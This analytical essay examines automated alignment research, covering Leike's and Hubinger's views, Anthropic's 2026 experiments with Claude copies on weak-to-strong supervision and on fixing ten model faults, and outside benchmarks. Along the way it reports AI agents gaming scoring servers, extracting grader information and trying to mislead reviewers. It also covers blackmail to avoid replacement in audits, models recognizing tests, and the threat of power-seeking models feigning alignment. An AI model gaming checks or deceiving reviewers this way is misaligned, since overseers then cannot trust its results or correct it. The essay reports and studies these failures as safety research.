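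Leike replied that he worries about this too. He expects a period when AI does more and more of the work but people still evaluate the important results and can adjust their instructions to the models when they notice a shared error. That should help with errors people can recognize, but if ten papers rest on a mistaken assumption that the reviewers also hold, the reviewers probably won't catch it.

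Pfau next argued that every part of research involves judgement, and that this judgement can't be inspected separately. A model that writes a new program decides how to organize it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. A company can't realistically check every such choice. Leike answered that most of them don't matter much. He is probably right, but a reviewer still needs judgement to find the few that do.

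They also disagreed about how long "human-level" would remain a good description. Leike thought developers could train a human-level researcher on data from human researchers and leave it to work out how to go further. Pfau expected a model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week to develop research taste that people cannot follow. Its supervisors would then have to let it direct the research by that taste or give up much of the speed. If this happened within months, people would have little time to check work at their own level.

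### Why Leike thinks the researcher is "in sight"

Leike bases his optimism partly on the work Claude took over during 2025. Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand at the start of the year, but Claude was writing almost all of it by the end. Claude could also carry out standard procedures mostly by itself, such as running evaluations or fine-tuning a model on examples. It audited other models for misalignment and did most of the reading of transcripts. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, it also passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives to job candidates.

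Most of this is engineering that Leike had expected the field to automate anyway. The interview is closest to the harder group of tasks, but a candidate with good ideas in an interview may still be poor at deciding which idea to drop after six months of ambiguous results.

According to a footnote in the essay, alignment managers informally polled around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to staff, a manager who would give up 10 percent must think the tools make the remaining staff at least 11 percent more productive, and one who would give up 25 percent must think the gain is at least 33 percent. These gains are large for an office tool but far smaller than the hundredfold increase that Leike described in 2023. Models have improved a good deal since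 the poll, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gain now.

His other evidence is that Claude became better behaved. In an automated audit, one AI system puts the model through a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model then scores the transcript. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released that May, and Opus 4.5 was better still. Early in 2025, Leike had been worried enough about models that cheated on tests and lied to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

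He was most struck by how well simple remedies worked. Anthropic added some training examples and reinforcement-learning prompts aimed at agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own does something harmful, such as blackmailing people to prevent its replacement. The measured rate of this behavior fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there.

The models may have only learned to recognize tests. Anthropic found that one training dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being in an evaluation, and removed it. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned, which is evidence against this worry, though not conclusive for more capable models. The audits also cover only scenarios someone thinks to try. In 2026 Anthropic still found Claude willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

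Leike accepts that all of this evidence comes from alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Greenblatt likewise says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that once models are "qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down".

### Working around missing research taste

Anthropic spent much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, and Leike admits that it made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team had answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its methods had little to improve. He counts automated alignment research itself as a hard fuzzy task, but he does not think the failure rules it out. He suggests several ways round it:

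- **Start where progress has a score.** Researchers can measure work on scalable oversight by the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a weak teacher and a strong model's best performance that a method closes. They can measure the alignment of released models with automated audits.
- **Write a rubric elsewhere.** People could set out what good work looks like, let AI optimize for it, and revise the rubric whenever the AI finds a way to cheat.
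- **Make many attempts.** AI can try ideas that a researcher with better taste would skip, and then filter the findings.
- **Replicate.** Models can repeat the most interesting experiments many times.
- **Train taste directly.** Developers could collect examples of good research decisions and fine-tune models on them.

Replication is good at exposing lucky results and careless mistakes, but repeating an experiment a hundred times won't reveal that it measures the wrong thing. Making many different attempts is riskier than replication, because someone has to choose the best results. If that judge is imperfect, more attempts will produce more results that look good for the wrong reasons, and the judge will tend to choose them.

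Scores have a similar weakness. Researchers need a task with known answers to measure a strong model's best performance, but the method has to work on tasks for which nobody has the answers. In a post on X in April, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He said this was why Anthropic had first set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight. Better oversight would let them move on to fuzzier problems, where people can supervise only weakly. For now, researchers are starting with measurable problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites the warning from Bowkis and colleagues and keeps to faults that benchmarks can detect.

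Leike's last reply to the taste problem is the most convincing. Decisions that depend on taste take up very little of his team's time, so AI could do everything else and leave those decisions to people. If they took 5 percent of the time, automating the rest could multiply output by up to 20. But the result would be a much faster human research team, and people would still limit its speed. The AI would also fall short of the automated researcher in his argument, which has to be trustworthy enough to take over the problem.

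Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to go further, both unproven. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't judge, but they would need a way to tell whether it had. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, as in debate, where two AI systems argue and a person decides a single disputed point. Existing methods of this kind cannot properly recombine pieces of evidence that share errors. Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments to test directly whether people can check the work. One would test AI on research projects that finished after its training data ends, so that the testers know the results but the AI doesn't. In another, one team would hide errors in a collection of AI-written papers and a second team would try to find them.

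### Where Evan Hubinger is more cautious

Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, two months before Leike's essay, and thanked Leike for comments on it. The two agree on a lot. Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned and that people can still oversee them by reading what they do. He calls using AI to solve the hard parts of alignment "a very good plan".

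Leike and Hubinger draw different conclusions from the recent progress. Leike finds it encouraging that simple remedies worked. Hubinger thinks they worked because the faults were easy to see: misaligned models wrote down their bad intentions, and researchers could provoke the behaviour in staged scenarios. If all alignment problems were like that, he would expect Anthropic to solve them. He thinks alignment could still prove as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far rules this out.

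In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from heavy training on tasks that reward influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company, at 20 to 25 percent. This was the highest figure he gave for any cause. Such training could favour models that seek power and pretend to be aligned so that nobody changes their goals. He wrote that developers had not yet done much of it but were clearly moving that way. Training an automated researcher to run its own projects for months might come close to this, which is an argument for the small, separate tasks that Leike favoured in 2023.

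Hubinger gives four reasons why people must work on the hard problems now. Automation is gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them. Researchers who have never worked on the hard problems won't know what to build the AI for or how well it is doing. And a company in a race may run out of time if it leaves everything to the end. The third reason bears most directly on Leike's argument, because people can check the work of a human-level AI only if they have the relevant expertise, which they get by doing the research.

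Leike shares the worry about time. In 2023 he thought an automated researcher would help alignment before it made AI much more capable, for two reasons. Large training runs take months, and the company could use the researcher in the meantime. The alignment field was also much smaller than the rest of AI research, so the same amount of help would benefit it more. By January 2026 he was writing that recursive self-improvement had begun and might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

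The second of his earlier reasons is also weaker now. A small field gains most from automation when researchers are scarce. Once AI copies do the research, progress depends more on how much computing power a company gives them, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got its share of computing power. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief, reports that he said Anthropic had not solved the alignment of superintelligence and was not clearly on course to do so. He considered current models low-risk but worried about what recursive self-improvement would produce.

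## What Claude has done in Anthropic's own alignment research

Leike advised starting automated researchers on problems where progress can be scored. Anthropic did this twice in 2026. In April it reported that copies of Claude had far outscored two of its researchers on a problem in scalable oversight. In August it reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models.

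### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The April problem was weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems on tasks the systems do better than they can, and they will sometimes reward the wrong answer. Researchers can study a small version of this now by having a weak teacher model label training examples, some of them wrongly, for a stronger student model to learn from. A student that only copies its teacher ends up no better. But the student may already have most of the relevant ability from its earlier training, and a good method would use the flawed labels to bring out that ability without passing on the mistakes.

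The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a method does this:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling. To illustrate with invented scores, if the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 would put the student at 64.6 percent and a PGR of 0.97 would put it at 79.4 percent.

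Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because the AI can judge whether an idea worked by one objective number. Like Leike, the company also hoped that a method that worked across many subjects would help train automated researchers for fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. In the full report on the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues add that handing over well-specified problems would free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

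### Nine copies of Claude and two researchers

The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. Their task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. They shared a forum for posting findings and a server that scored their attempts. The copies chose their own ideas and experiments. In five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

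Many of their ideas were simple. One method with a PGR of 0.68 trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. That way, the doubtful labels were less likely to undo what the student had learned from the more trustworthy ones.

The comparison favours Claude in some ways. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could devise new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring. With enough attempts, some will score well by luck, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the winning method is.

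In a more informative test, the researchers applied the two leading methods to new tasks, checking mathematics and computer code. They adjusted the methods' settings but did not otherwise change them. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it relied on the student's initial guesses and the student was much weaker at code.

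The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". Anthropic's announcement describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore does not show whether the 0.97 method would have worked. The researchers suspect that the signal they got from Sonnet 4 was too weak, but they also think that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

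The agents also gamed the scoring. Some found patterns that revealed the right answers without the teacher's help, and some extracted information from the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Although the score was objective, people still had to check how the agents had earned it, and the researchers disqualified the gamed entries they found.

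The experiment gives some support to Leike's suggestion that many attempts might make up for missing research taste. When all nine copies started without separate directions, they soon converged on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human PGR. But making many attempts helped because the server could identify the good ideas.

### Ten faults with benchmarks

The August study used Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small open models with two to seven billion parameters. It covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), privacy violations and reward hacking. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the scores and tried again. Claude could not have the small model imitate Claude or any other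 stronger model, and a monitor checked each method's code before it ran.

Like PGR, the score measures the share of a gap that a method closes, in this case the "safety gap" between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean, so the score falls to zero if a method leaves any one of them unimproved. Claude closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap. The gains carried over to a benchmark that Claude had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly persisted in Petri, a tool for automated audits.

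Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that the fixes for all ten faults lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The reward-hacking fix also lowered the score on school mathematics by 10 points. All of these methods passed the check on general ability, because at the sample sizes used a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. The check can therefore miss a moderate decline in ability.

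For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while Claude's winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, though someone who could see that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

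Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the average human proposal. The fairer comparison is between the best methods, and Anthropic reports that Claude's was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The company treats the result as evidence for dividing the work so that Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

Starting Claude from a researcher's idea did not help either, since thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which Claude chose its own direction. This suggests that a good first idea matters little when Claude can test 150 ideas and see their scores. The result is much weaker evidence about the value of human direction on a problem that allows only three or four attempts.

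The experiment closest to Leike's plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

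That ratio makes the result look better than it is, because the production procedure has to cover many more than ten faults and the early version had already received some alignment training. The 65 percent is also a weaker result than it looks next to the main experiments, which used Petri as an independent test of methods that Claude had developed on other benchmarks. In this experiment, Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose its training data, so the same kind of audit was both the target and the test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive the heavy reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

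A monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In the others, agents made their training data resemble the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models might not reveal them.

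Anthropic first released the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version drops "reliably" from the title and adds "well-characterized" before "alignment failures". The new title is more accurate, since the method cannot work on faults that are new or too rare to measure.

### Claude's judgement in everyday research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote in June 2026, gives some evidence on less tidy work. The company reviewed records of its researchers using Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's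 next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

Beating a step known to have been a mistake is fairly easy, and Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a like-for-like comparison. A footnote reports that when the same test was run on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If we take 64 and 20 percent at face value, a researcher would have to choose badly more than two thirds of the time for Claude's choice to be better more often than not. Claude has improved since November, but on these figures it is more useful for a second opinion when a project is going badly than for running a project.

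In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. The question was also about output, which can quadruple without a team learning four times as much. Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, and that people remain better at picking research problems, judging whether a result is believable and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Leike would leave these decisions to people for now.

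In the essay, Anthropic is much less confident about alignment than about engineering. It lists alignment under full recursive self-improvement among the things it is "least certain about". Models might be well aligned and have enough research taste to find solutions people have missed, or enough wisdom to stop if they found none. Or the occasional misalignment of today's models could grow as each generation builds the next, until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

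For that reason Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, and it expected to slow or pause its own if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, but by November it was delaying its next model without waiting for the others.

### Tests by outside researchers

Three groups outside Anthropic tested AI on machine-learning research in the second half of 2026, and their results look contradictory.

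The most favourable results come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested judgement separately from programming. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI coder carried them out. *TasteVal* compared each model on eight tasks with the best attempt by a human expert who had the same coder and computing budget. The expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

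Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reported a much less favourable result. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and thousands of dollars to answer each. The original papers' authors then reviewed the papers Claude wrote. Claude had completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Claude had tested its hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems while it was working, but Claude mostly responded by adding caveats.

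Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, asked models in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently developed. The models had never seen the human technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

| Test | Model | Task | Human comparison | Result |
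|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Raise one score | Two researchers tuning known methods for a week | PGR of 0.97 against 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Raise several scores at once | Ideas from 28 researchers who saw no results | AI better on all seven faults compared |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Opus 4.8 and 5.5 | Raise a score with limited computing | Best expert attempt, same budget | 0.84 and 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |
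| Owen and Bye | Recent frontier models | Invent a training technique | A successful published technique | At most 15 percent of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Answer an open question | The standard of a leading conference | Both papers rejected |

Opus 4.8, which appears in three of these tests, beat the 28 researchers, scored slightly below the experts in TasteVal (though well within the margin of error) and failed with Kirgis's reviewers. Since the model was the same, the results must differ largely because of the tasks and the people it was compared with. Matching an idea that a researcher submitted without testing is much easier than matching months of work by specialists. Epoch AI set an even higher standard by picking a technique that had already succeeded, since most human attempts to invent one presumably fail.

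Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score in versions of four of their tasks, so the model had to judge its own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, but with only four tasks the drop is not statistically significant. Kirgis's agents had no score and had to decide for themselves when they had properly answered a question.

Epoch AI's task required invention, which explains some of the remaining difference. In the August study, Claude mostly refined published techniques, and 98 percent of its methods for sycophancy were variations on just one. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so a person can do well on these tasks without inventing anything.

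Newer models may do better on the open-ended tests, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with later systems. On TasteVal, the leading models' efficiency at reaching an expert's answer has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their ability to improve on that answer has grown much more slowly, with the quality of their final answers doubling only about every 15 months. In all five tests, people chose the problem to work on.
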